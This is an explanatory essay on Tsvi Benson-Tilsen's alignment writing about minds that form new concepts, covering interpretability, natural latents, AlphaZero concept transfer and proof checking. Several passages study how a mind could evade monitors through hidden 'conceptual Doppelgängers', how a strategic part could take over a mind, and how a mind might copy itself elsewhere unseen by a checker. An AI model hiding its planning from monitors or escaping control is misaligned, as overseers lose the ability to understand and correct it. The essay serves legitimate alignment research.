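# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's “The Fraught Voyage of Aligned Novelty” and the alignment of minds that form new concepts

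## What the essay claims and why the problem is hard to avoid

*The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* is an essay about AI alignment, the problem of building artificial intelligence that has the effects people want. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen completed it on 11 March 2023 and published it on his blog and on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on alignment. The essay concerns a mind that keeps producing ideas its makers do not have. Benson-Tilsen argues that the makers will struggle to tell what such a mind is thinking or what it will do, and that they do not know how to specify what it should try to do.

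Benson-Tilsen trained in mathematics and logic. He joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, in June 2017, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*. He has since left the field to work on enhancing human intelligence, as he states on the funding site Manifund. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (2025), he told newcomers that the essay compresses some of the core challenges of alignment, in a form that "probably won't be very useful to you". The warning is fair, because the essay consists of nested bullet points, many only a sentence long, that rely on definitions from companion essays. It contains no experiments and no solution, and it breaks off with a series of questions, including what values are and how they fit into a mind. Readers can therefore judge it only as a diagnosis, by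 asking whether the difficulties it describes are real and whether they can be avoided.

The first half, headed "Understanding", is about an observer trying to understand a mind as it grows. The mind changes while it runs, like the ship described by the philosopher Otto Neurath, which sailors must rebuild on the open sea. It acquires ideas and habits of thought that humans lack. Much of its structure is in a form that even the mind itself cannot examine, and conclusions that an observer draws from one part of it seldom hold after a large change of circumstances.

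The second half, "Agency", is about what the mind does with its understanding. Benson-Tilsen uses "agent" loosely for a mind that has large effects on the world, and "values" for the direction in which it pushes the world. He argues that a mind that gains enough new understanding will probably become an agent, and that existing ideas about values do not explain what sets this direction or how anyone could choose it. The halves depend on each other because a mind that nobody could follow would do little harm if it had no effects, and a powerful agent would be easier to correct if people could follow its thinking.

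### Novelty and provisional elements

Benson-Tilsen uses "novelty" to mean understanding that is new to a mind and does not readily translate into what the mind already has. He uses "understanding" broadly, so someone who can walk understands walking even if they can't explain how they do it. An element is any part of a mind's structure, such as a concept, a skill, a habit or a goal. In companion notes from January 2023, he distinguished four overlapping ways that something new can relate to the rest of a mind.

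Endosystemic novelty fits into the mind the way existing elements do. A new word is a simple example. Diasystemic novelty consists of many shifts across existing elements, as when a person picks up the habit of investigating boundaries and starts to apply it automatically to every subject. Parasystemic novelty forms a tight cluster with loose ties to everything else. Benson-Tilsen thinks most people hold quantum mechanics this way, alongside an everyday physics that it doesn't change. Ectosystemic novelty stays outside the mind or barely attached to it, like a foreign language on first encounter.

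Which label applies depends on whose mind is being described. A way of thinking that a machine has worked into everything it does is diasystemic for the machine, but ectosystemic for the people watching unless they learn it too. Diasystemic novelty causes observers the most trouble because it can change what the old elements do while each still looks familiar. Benson-Tilsen thinks very capable minds may need it and outsiders are more likely to miss it.

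His other basic term is "provisional". An element is provisional when a mind ought to treat it as open to revision, even if the mind wrongly treats it as finished. One of his examples is the mathematical concept of a function, which mathematicians repeatedly made broader and more abstract while keeping much of its earlier character, such as the ability to apply one function to the result of another. Some elements never stop being provisional. A mind's picture of itself is one, because what it depicts grows whenever the mind does. So an observer's correct description of what a concept does in a mind today may be wrong after the mind has grown.

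### Why anyone would want such a mind

People could avoid this problem by building only machines that think in familiar ways, but those machines would not provide the new understanding that people want. In *The voyage of novelty*, a 2023 essay on his blog, Benson-Tilsen starts from the premise that people want artificial general intelligence so that they can understand things they have not yet understood. His example is a set of workable designs for nanomachines, together with a way of thinking that produces such designs quickly. People could learn what the machine has learned, or they could use the machine the way one hires a plumber without knowing any plumbing, as Benson-Tilsen puts it in the main essay. Either way, the machine must have understanding that its makers lacked, and that same understanding makes it hard to follow.

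Benson-Tilsen's argument applies to the demand for discoveries, which is only part of the demand for AI. Much of the demand is for labour, and a machine restricted to ideas that people already have could still save them a great deal of it.

He also allows that some unfamiliar knowledge is safe enough. He calls structure "hand-holdable" when people can keep a mind's use of it from becoming dangerous, even if they don't have it themselves. Nobody knows exactly why AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, makes a particular chess move, but its skill is limited to a narrow kind of game. Science isn't limited in this way, because scientists keep rearranging their thoughts to describe new phenomena. People also can't keep a mind safe by approving its discoveries one at a time. Benson-Tilsen points out that each idea needed to make a nuclear weapon from spare junk in a garage might be harmless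 alone, and that nobody knows how to enforce a ban on a weapon that easy to make.

### Freezing the mind once it is capable

Suppose developers let the mind grow until it is capable enough to be useful, and then stop it from changing. They could study this fixed object for as long as they liked before relying on it.

Benson-Tilsen argued against this in *A strong mind continues its trajectory of creativity* (2023), six weeks before he completed the main essay. A mind far more capable than every mind around it cannot have copied its extra understanding from them, because they do not have it. Something about the mind must therefore generate new understanding, and he calls the resulting growth a trajectory of creativity. (A mind might also get ahead by pooling what many people know separately. In his notes on the kinds of novelty, he is inclined to count the pooling itself as diasystemic novelty.)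 Whatever generated the extra understanding will probably generate more, so the developers' plan works only if they can switch that source off and keep the rest.

He granted that they can for the AI systems of early 2023. Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numerical weights, and nearly all of its new structure comes from that outside process. Once training stops, the network behaves as a fixed function. He suspects that a strong mind would be different, but describes his reasons only as "gestures".

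Benson-Tilsen compares training to evolution. Evolution produced the human brain, but scientific ideas come from people's own thinking, and they would keep coming if genetic evolution stopped. Training could likewise produce a network that has its own ways of learning and keeps them after training ends. Since nobody understands creativity well enough to design it, Benson-Tilsen expects a strong mind would have to find its own sources of creativity. Its makers would then know of no part they could switch off to stop it from being creative.

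Benson-Tilsen also argues that a substantial part of creativity is working out how to apply ideas one already has. A chess player who knows the general advice to develop pieces quickly still has to work out what it means in a particular position, where the best move may block a bishop but stop the opponent's plan. Small solutions can also accumulate. Early scribes recorded a word that was hard to write by joining a sign for its general meaning to a sign for its sound, and he speculates that whole scripts grew out of such improvised solutions. He sees no clear line in that process between using old signs and inventing new ones.

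The comparison with evolution is good enough to refute a developer who thinks that ending training solves the problem. The chess player and the scribes show that using a mind requires some invention. But neither example shows that the inventions must stay in the mind afterwards, and the plan to freeze the mind depends on whether they must. Benson-Tilsen acknowledged that a mind could conceivably do the creative work and keep no trace of it, though the separation struck him as "delicate, probably unnatural".

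In the comments under *A strong mind continues its trajectory of creativity*, a reader objected that neural networks already separate the two. They do a lot of reasoning during a task and then discard it, so the separation can hardly be so delicate, or even so unnatural. Benson-Tilsen answered that humans do something in certain language tasks that is crucial to their intelligence, and that a language model doesn't do it even when it performs the same tasks well. If he is right, the reasoning that networks discard is the wrong kind to support the objection. But he did not say what humans do that models don't, so nobody can test his answer on a newer model.

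Another commenter expected long-term memory to arrive anyway because it is so useful. The objector saw reasons for and against it, since memory also lets odd behaviour build up, and pointed out that Microsoft had cut short its Bing chatbot's conversations for that reason. Benson-Tilsen replied that if training ever yields a strong mind, it will be because training found a network that contains its own machinery for learning how to figure things out, and that machinery then did much of the work of developing the mind. Pausing the training, he wrote, would not turn that machinery off. He added that he would be surprised if the architectures he knew of produced such a thing.

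This defends the comparison with evolution but leaves the objection about discarded reasoning mostly unanswered. A network with fixed weights might contain an inner learner that forms new concepts during a long task. But if the operators clear the record when the task ends, the next run starts from the same point as the last. Novelty would recur in every run, but it would not accumulate across runs, and a long voyage of novelty requires it to. How much this improves safety depends on how far a mind can get in a single run and on whether the operators do clear the record.

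On that last point, the objector's description still fits the weights of deployed models, but it fits the whole system less well. Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni, in Google Research's *The sleep framework* (October 2026), describe language models as largely static once deployed. Developers freeze the weights at that point, as the news site Transformer explained in *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), and a chatbot that seems to remember a user is reading notes from a separate database. A model that writes down a new method and reads it back the following week has still carried that method forward, though people can open and delete a file of notes far more easily than they can undo a change spread across the weights.

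Researchers are also trying to remove the barrier. Behrouz and Mirrokni propose a "sleep" phase in which a model would keep absorbing new facts without losing old ones. Google had earlier presented HOPE, a model designed so that some of its weights update immediately in response to new information while others stay stable. HOPE had at most 1.3 billion parameters, against an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Transformer that the method behind it was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Developers can still freeze their models, and they ordinarily do. The pressure against freezing is as much commercial as technical, because employers value workers who get better at a job by doing it, and a frozen system does not.

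### A mind that understands without acting

The other way to avoid the problem is to let the mind grow but keep it from acting. It would find things out and explain them, and people would decide what to do. In *Possibilizing vs actualizing*, from December 2022, Benson-Tilsen asked whether the work can be divided this way. For example, a competitive speedcuber studies the Rubik's cube, puts it down, and works out the moves, which makes the solution possible, before picking the cube up and turning the faces to carry it out. One way to generalise the contrast is that preparation brings many different goals nearer, while action brings only a few nearer.

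He found the distinction intuitive, partly because preparation seems safer than action, but he was not sure it was real. Gaining knowledge often takes experiments, which are actions. He also thought that whether a piece of mental activity is mere preparation depends on the rest of the mind. If so, developers could not select for harmless preparation unless they already understood the mind, and the plan was meant to work without that understanding.

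In the main essay, Benson-Tilsen also lists reasons to expect agency to arrive along with novelty, even if nobody asks for it. The reasons vary in strength, and the best one concerns investigation. To gain a lot of novelty, a mind has to explore unfamiliar territory on its own, where nobody can tell it in advance what to look for. It must pick questions, choose what to try and drop lines of inquiry that fail, all of which is purposeful conduct. This argument has a premise one can examine, and it supports the conclusion that the mind will have some agency, but not that it will have large effects on the world. A mathematician can hunt cunningly for a proof for years and leave everything else alone. Benson-Tilsen is cautious, writing that autonomous investigation "maybe can't be separated out from agency".

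Benson-Tilsen's *Does novel understanding imply novel agency / values?*, written in October 2022, also argues that understanding sought for one purpose turns out to serve others. The scientists who first studied radioactive material were curious and hoped for abundant energy, but what they learned made nuclear weapons possible. The history supports this argument, which extends easily to a machine that has learned how people and institutions work. But the argument shows only that such knowledge would strengthen an agent if there were one.

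He tries to close that gap in the same essay by arguing that understanding is useless without agency. A computer simulation of a coffee cup is knowledge of a sort, but it does not help anyone pick up the cup or talk about it until something connects the simulation to those abilities. Somebody also has to work out what the knowledge means in each new situation. He concedes that the agency need not be new, since a person who has a fresh idea is still roughly the same agent afterwards. But new agency is needed when understanding arrives faster than the existing agent can absorb it. (Whether new understanding also changes what a mind values is a separate question.) This is a serious difficulty for a machine that only gives advice, because people would be the existing agent and the machine might be much quicker than they are. They could take its advice slowly, but that would make the machine less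 useful.

His argument from search is weaker because it assumes the point in dispute, that minds have agency. He argues that the harder the problem people set a program to solve, the more understanding the program must find, and the more likely it is to be able to keep finding more without limit. He writes that anything that can do this is a mind, and that minds have agency.

Other items on the list are conjectures. Benson-Tilsen states that a mind which gains a lot of structure becomes strategically coherent, but the essay gives no reason for this. He also suggests that some ideas, such as the idea of truth in general as a topic worth investigating, may be easiest for an agent to discover, and he asks how they could be found without agency. That is a fair challenge, but the lack of an answer is weak evidence for a prediction. Together, the arguments make it likely that the mind will search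 purposefully and be well equipped to pursue any other goal it might acquire. He still needs a reason to expect the mind to direct those abilities at the world outside itself.

His candidate is a small amount of strategic behaviour that spreads. In *Wildfire of strategicness*, another 2023 essay from his blog, he supposes that someone has built a mind that makes many difficult goals achievable but pursues none of them. Then some part of it begins to choose actions for their effect on the long-term future. That part recruits the capabilities around it, and each one helps it recruit more, as a fire spreads through dry grass. He reasons that the rest of the mind will not resist, because resisting would mean pushing strongly towards a goal, and he has assumed that the rest does not do this. If the rest did understand enough to detect and stop a takeover, the strategic part could use that understanding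 to take over.

One reader pointed out that a mind can lack goals as a whole while some of its parts have them, so some parts might well resist. Another asked for the mechanism, and Benson-Tilsen replied with an invented scenario that he said was not meant to be realistic. He had already called the argument "very far from" watertight and said it could fail because minds that people select for creativity might guard against takeovers, which would shut out new ideas. He also did not explain where the first strategic behaviour would come from. He presented the wildfire as a conjecture, but in the main essay he writes without this caution that a little strategic behaviour "can collapse the mind into a world-optimizer".

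## Understanding what a growing mind is thinking

If people can neither stop a creative mind from changing nor keep it from acting, someone has to follow its thoughts as it grows. People do this with one another every day, and Benson-Tilsen tried to explain how in *gemini modeling* (2022). The name refers to twins, not to Google's Gemini.

### Knowing a thought by having it

His example is Alice, who usually eats Cheerios for breakfast. One morning she comes downstairs and doesn't fetch a bowl, a spoon or milk. Then she notices green bananas on the counter and goes to the cupboard for the cereal. Most people can work out that Alice thought the Cheerios had run out, saw from the bananas that Bob had been shopping, and concluded that there was cereal after all.

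Anyone who works out that Alice thinks "there are Cheerios in the cupboard" has the same thought in their own head. They know what follows from it and what would prove it false, and they can learn more about it without watching her. A forester predicting where a tree will fall, by contrast, relies on a picture of the tree's weight and shape, and has no part of the tree itself in their head. To find out whether the trunk has termites, the forester has to go back to the tree.

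Benson-Tilsen uses the term "gemini modeling" for understanding an element of another mind by having the same element in one's own. Empathy often accompanies gemini modeling, but he treats the two as distinct. For example, a person can imitate a silly friend by acting sillier, without sharing any of the friend's particular beliefs.

Gemini modeling requires the observer to have the same element as the observed mind, in a mental context similar enough for the element to play the same role. Benson-Tilsen compares the element to a human gene. The gene can do much of its normal job when spliced into a mouse embryo, because the embryo has the machinery to switch genes on and use their products. It can't do that job in a laboratory machine that only copies DNA. In the comments under the essay, he added that matching a few known connections isn't enough. The element should also lead both minds to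 the same thing if they investigate it further.

Benson-Tilsen values such understanding because, under this standard, the observer's copy develops as the original does, so conclusions drawn from it can survive the mind's growth. The standard also covers connections that neither mind has explored yet, but an observer can check only the known ones. In the main essay, he asks how people could manage with less than the full context of the other mind, and he has no answer.

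### How an observer loses track

The simplest way for an observer to lose track of an element is for the element to change. A growing mind rebuilds itself as it goes, like Neurath's ship, and a capable one will use its own abilities to do so. The observer is left with a twin of something that no longer exists, and may not notice until the mind does something that the old element would not have led it to do, which may take a while. The concept of a function, for example, grew from roughly a formula to any rule that gives one output for each input. Someone with the old concept and someone with the new one agree about every formula, so they discover their difference only when they meet a function that no formula expresses. Benson-Tilsen suggests that people may have to grow in ways that parallel the mind's growth to keep up with such elements.

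An element can also stay the same while its context changes. A piece of code, for example, behaves differently after someone rewrites a function it calls. Benson-Tilsen gives two examples from minds. An agent that keeps its goal but changes its decision theory, the rule by which it turns beliefs and goals into choices, may act very differently. And if a mind starts to reject contradictions as a habit, every sentence it accepts takes on a new meaning, because accepting one sentence now commits it to rejecting others. Inspecting the goal or the sentence would not reveal these changes. A programmer would find the fault by running the whole program, and an observer could similarly watch how the mind behaves in many situations, but this is little help to an observer who wants to know what the mind will do before it acts.

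Benson-Tilsen argues that each new idea people lack also makes the ideas they share with a growing mind stranger, because it becomes part of the context for those shared ideas. The problem is worse when the mind changes very fast, because it then needs ideas suited to constant revision, and a human mind can't provide the same conditions for them.

Sometimes the observer never had the element at all. Benson-Tilsen imagines a layperson listening to set theorists talk about "HOD mice" and the "proper forcing axiom". The listener can tell that the set theorists are reasoning about objects of some kind, but can't draw the important conclusions or check the reasoning, which may skip premises that every set theorist knows. The layperson knows that they are lost, but they wouldn't notice if the set theorists found a powerful new method of thinking that showed itself first in their set theory, because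 the conversation would be as baffling as before.

A layperson can study set theory, but it is uncertain whether people could always study a machine's ideas in the same way. Benson-Tilsen's *Are there cognitive realms?* (2022), which he describes as especially speculative, explores whether there could be fundamentally different ways of thinking, each with no limit on what it can come to understand. Minds might specialise in ways that don't mix, like decks in the card game Magic: The Gathering. Combining half of one strong deck with half of another would probably make a much weaker deck, because each relied on its own combinations of cards. But all minds face the same limits on what they can learn from evidence and compute, which may push them towards similar forms.

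A reviewer of that essay offered the reassurance that a learning algorithm invented by people can plausibly represent no wider a range of ideas than the human brain can, because inventing it suggests that people can translate it into their own thinking. Even if this is right, it means only that people could in principle acquire the machine's ideas, but an observer has to acquire them by the time the machine uses them.

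The mind itself may be unable to explain what it is thinking. Benson-Tilsen calls an element of a mind explicit when the rest of the mind can connect it with whatever it is relevant to. For example, he finds it much easier to type his computer password than to say it aloud, so the password is explicit to him in one way and not in another. New ideas usually start out inexplicit, and the sources of a mind's creativity tend to stay that way, so an observer can't learn much about them by asking the mind.

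The observer may still know what an inexplicit element allows the mind to do. Someone who hires a plumber knows that the plumber can fix a shut-off valve but can't soundproof a room. This knowledge becomes incomplete when the mind connects the element with something new and gains an ability the observer had no reason to expect. Until then, the observer's list of the mind's abilities is correct, so there is no error to find.

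A mind may also have two elements that deal with the same thing. In *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (2022), Benson-Tilsen considers people who monitor a machine's concept of a coffee cup to know when it is thinking about coffee cups. The machine might also be able to calculate how to move an object of a certain shape and density without connecting the calculation with coffee. It could then make plans for the cup while the monitored concept stayed inactive. He calls the second element a conceptual Doppelgänger of the first. People have them too. For example, the concepts of the morning star and the evening star were Doppelgängers for anyone who didn't know that the two were the same object. He also imagines a patient with a brain injury who talks as if blind but reaches straight for the cup's handle.

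Doppelgängers need not involve deceit, and a deceitful one might be easier to find. Suppose a machine displayed innocent thoughts while doing its real planning with a hidden copy of the same concept. Benson-Tilsen thinks people might be able to find the copy by looking for other structure that carries much the same information. The search becomes much harder if the Doppelgänger covers only part of the subject, is spread through many other skills, or exists only when the mind reconstructs it for a task. Punishing a mind for thinking about a subject would tend to produce Doppelgängers, because the mind would look for the nearest unpunished way to think about it.

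A Doppelgänger would show up as skill with something the mind does not appear to be thinking about, like the patient's accurate reach. With a long plan, though, the skill might not show until the mind acts. The two elements might also merge later and become more powerful. Mathematicians worked with several precursors of group theory before they unified them, and Benson-Tilsen points out that the rich theory that followed would have been hard to infer from the precursors.

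These examples show that each failure is possible, but not how common it would be. Most come from human life, where people still understand each other fairly well. Benson-Tilsen accepts that gemini modeling usually works between humans, and his argument depends on a growing machine differing from humans much more than humans differ from each other.

### Natural abstractions

The main opposing view comes from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who studies what he calls natural abstractions. These are concepts that very different minds would arrive at because the world makes them useful. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth gives the example of gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving, so detailed knowledge of the molecules soon becomes useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume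 still help, whether the mind making the prediction is a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

Wentworth and David Lorell made part of this idea exact in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, which could be two separate portions of the gas. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

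- **Mediation:** for someone who knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observation is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions. The bias of a die meets only the first if each observation is a single roll, because one roll doesn't reveal the bias.

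If Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, it must account for all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Alice can work out Λ from either observation, so Λ is part of what X₁ and X₂ share, and Bob's variable must determine it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, or X₂, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if she could work out Λ from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

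The theorem is a good argument against the view that an alien mind must be alien throughout. If Alice is a human and Bob is a machine, her concept of temperature can be recovered from whatever concepts the machine uses. But understanding a machine's new concept requires translating the other way, with the machine as Alice. The theorem then applies only where people already make the same predictions as the machine, and new understanding is most valuable where they don't. Natural latents also don't always exist, and when one does, the theorem shows that a translation exists but not how to find it. The theorem also doesn't imply that the machine keeps the information in a single place, so a machine could satisfy it and still have Doppelgängers. Wentworth acknowledges in the 2025 update that the theory covers which information a mind needs much better than how the mind represents it.

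There is evidence that minds converge on similar concepts, even though nothing guarantees it. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly picked out the concept before they hear the word. AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts.

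The disagreement is largely about which concepts converge. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, the view that machines will have alien concepts where it matters, and gave it a probability of about 10–20%. If that view is right, he wrote, interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained models) can offer only weak rules of thumb.

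Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in such a machine. He expects bigger differences from human thought in concepts that concern action, and the biggest in concepts that depend on the mind's own workings. For example, he said, whether something is "easy to understand" depends on who is trying to understand it, and a machine might have nothing corresponding to effort. He added that human values depend heavily on the workings of human minds. Another commenter answered that a machine would need a concept of human values to predict people, because their values affect what they do. This is a plausible reason to expect the machine to represent human values, but it doesn't help an observer understand the machine's concepts of itself.

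### Searching for unfamiliar concepts

In an online discussion, Benson-Tilsen complained that empirical researchers trying to identify a model's concepts search only for ones they can recognise, and don't try to deal with Doppelgängers, diasystemic novelty or the sources of a mind's creativity. He later made a partial exception for research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which aims to make a model report what it knows. He thought the statement of that problem took account of Doppelgängers, but that none of the proposed solutions did.

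One respondent answered that researchers had not yet studied these things, but that this didn't mean they couldn't. The respondent guessed that only 100 to 1,000 people worked on interpretability as their day job, and suggested comparing what vision models and language models learn. Another replied that Doppelgängers were already a standard criticism of sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a network's activity into individual features. This respondent also expected people who study how networks change during training to run into diasystemic novelty. But when Benson-Tilsen asked about results, the respondent knew of no clear progress.

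Benson-Tilsen described an experiment that would address diasystemic novelty. A system without an explicit grasp of probability would practise gambling games and simple physical predictions. An interpreter with access to only part of the system would have to notice that probabilistic reasoning was emerging in many of its skills at once. Benson-Tilsen considered even this an easy version, because the interpreter would already understand probability. He favours theory and did not particularly recommend the experiment. He also doesn't regard language models as minds, so he can set aside almost any result from current systems as irrelevant, which makes his complaint difficult to answer with evidence. He predicted that interpretability would halt when a mind began to produce concepts new to humanity.

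Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to find chess concepts that AlphaZero has and humans lack, and to teach them to grandmasters. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a simple direction along which the preferred line scored higher at every step. They focused on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

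They then filtered the candidate concepts. For each one, they looked for a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the example positions. They trained the student on some examples and tested it on others to see whether it could apply what it had learned. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

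Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the last stage. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. The four found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

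In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later made it worthwhile to sacrifice the queen. Each of these ideas is familiar to strong players, but the combination surprised them. Schut and colleagues conceded it wasn't clear exactly what this position had in common with another example of the same concept.

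The result counts against the strong form of Benson-Tilsen's prediction, since people do seem to have learned something from a machine that human games had not taught them. The evidence is thin, however. The researchers compared the AI students with others trained on random positions, but the grandmasters had no such comparison, so the lesson may simply have encouraged them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, think it less likely with players of this standard, and call the study a proof of concept. The filtering also favoured success, because it selected concepts that another player could learn from examples. (The 97.6% is not a measure of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people, since many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position.)

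Gemini modeling also requires more than finding the same move. The grandmasters could have learned a different rule that agrees with AlphaZero's on these puzzles, and a few puzzles per concept aren't enough to tell the two apart. The study also didn't test what happens when a mind changes, because AlphaZero stayed the same throughout. The search looked for one simple direction at a time, and could have missed any Doppelgängers. The grandmasters also knew that AlphaZero was trying to win at chess, an advantage that an observer of a growing mind might lack.

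## Predicting a mind's effects without following its thoughts

An observer who can't follow a mind's thoughts may still be able to predict their effects. In the main essay, Benson-Tilsen uses "comprehend" for the most durable knowledge of this sort. To comprehend an element is to know it well enough that some conclusions about it hold across a very wide range of future contexts, including ones nobody has seen yet. The observer may know almost nothing else about the element. Gemini modeling would provide such knowledge where feasible, but Benson-Tilsen also describes several cases in which the observer can do without this modeling.

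### Cases where the details don't matter

The clearest case is a simple computer program that plays chess perfectly. A chess position is won if one side can force checkmate whatever the opponent does. Suppose the program always picks a move that keeps the position won and brings the forced mate closer. If mate is at most n moves away before the program moves, it is at most n − 1 moves away after any reply by the opponent, so the program will give mate within n moves. An observer can conclude this without knowing any of the moves in advance or following the vast number of positions that the program searches.

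Benson-Tilsen adds that the program would have no other effects unless its opponent tries to produce some. An opponent might, for instance, steer the game so that the program's replies spell out a message to a spectator. He refers readers to the idea of a KANSI, a "known-algorithm non-self-improving" agent. The chess program fits that description because its makers know how it chooses each move, and it doesn't rewrite itself between moves.

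Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, follows no algorithm that anyone knows. He keeps having new ideas about a position, so his understanding of it is provisional. A spectator can still guess that he will win without following those ideas. But the guess rests on his record, so it is less reliable the less his next opponent resembles the ones he has beaten. It would have been wrong in 1997, when he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. His record also helps predict only his chess results, and nobody could have worked out from his games that he would go into Russian opposition politics.

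An observer can draw a firmer conclusion about a Bayesian reasoner, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses and revises them by a fixed rule. Suppose the reasoner doesn't know whether a coin is fair or lands heads 70% of the time, and starts by treating the two as equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the biased coin by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the coin is biased, 100 tosses will give about 70 heads, and the odds will reach about 1.4⁷⁰ × 0.6³⁰, or more than 3,700 to 1. An observer who knows the coin is biased can predict where the reasoner's opinion will probably end up without seeing any of the tosses, even though that opinion shifts with each one.

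According to Benson-Tilsen, this requires the reasoner to start with a wide enough range of hypotheses, since a reasoner that gave the biased-coin hypothesis zero probability would never come to believe it. The reasoner also has to be "cartesian", which means roughly that it is separate from what it studies, so its thoughts don't alter the coin and the coin doesn't alter how it thinks. A mind that studies and changes itself does not meet that condition.

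When a problem has a single answer that anyone can check, the observer can ignore how it was found. Someone who wants the two prime factors of 8,051 can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer, even if a hostile mind supplied it. The uniqueness matters as much as the check. If a thousand answers would pass, whoever does the search also chooses which one to hand over, and the check does not restrict that choice. The essay cites Yudkowsky's name for this difficulty, the "X-and-only-X" problem. It may be easy to verify that a result has property X, but much harder to verify that the process behind it was aiming only at X.

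An agent known to want only X would be the most useful case, because what the observer knows would still hold as the mind grows. The observer might be unable to predict any of the agent's actions or understand any of its thinking, but could conclude that the agent will use whatever it learns to pursue X. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the observer reaches this conclusion "somehow, by assumption", and he offers no method for establishing that a mind wants only one thing. X would also have to be something people could accept a powerful agent pursuing without limit.

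### What a proof checker settles

Computer-checked mathematics is close to a search with a checkable answer, and AI systems now produce a lot of it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Readers had little chance of judging them by following the model's thoughts, since OpenAI published ten summaries of its reasoning, as the company explained in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026).

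About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. That figure comes from the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide on a blog for mathematicians learning the language. Lean's checker tests each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. If the proof passes, a reader can ignore how the model found it and whether anybody finds it intuitive.

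The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and, as Retraction Watch reported, a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three came with Lean code. A proof checker would have rejected a proof that relied on a wrong sign, so the episode illustrates how checking protected the other manuscripts from such errors.

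A checked proof is only as informative as the statement it proves. The Xena Project's guide gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The proof checker Lean accepts this as a properly formed statement. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it could pass. Accidentally stating a different theorem that happened to be true would be worse, because a proof of that theorem could pass.

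Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that have Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper's main result is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a later corollary.

Somebody therefore has to read the statement, which can be hard work. The company Axiom has produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. To be sure what the proof establishes, a reader would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena guide reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. Its author considered the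 fact that Axiom's code proved the statement to be by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right. Mathematicians have known these groups for decades. If a machine instead stated its theorems in concepts of its own, readers would have to learn those concepts before they could use the checked proof, so they would again be trying to follow the machine's thoughts.

The essay also assumes a perfect implementation, but checkers have bugs. Lean's release notes for July 2026 describe a fix for a bug that could make the checker accept any theorem, including a false one. Three days before the fix, a researcher had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, which passed only because it exploited the bug, according to the account skybrian quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers released the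 fix an hour after receiving the report. They could do so because the checker is software that people wrote and can study, and it doesn't change while they study it.

Even a perfect checker determines only whether a proof is valid. Its result depends on the text of the statement and the proof, and would be the same if the mind that wrote them had spent the previous hour copying itself onto other computers. Most theorems have many valid proofs, so the mind can also choose which one to hand over. Checking the proof doesn't limit what people do with the theorem, which might show them how to break a widely used cipher.

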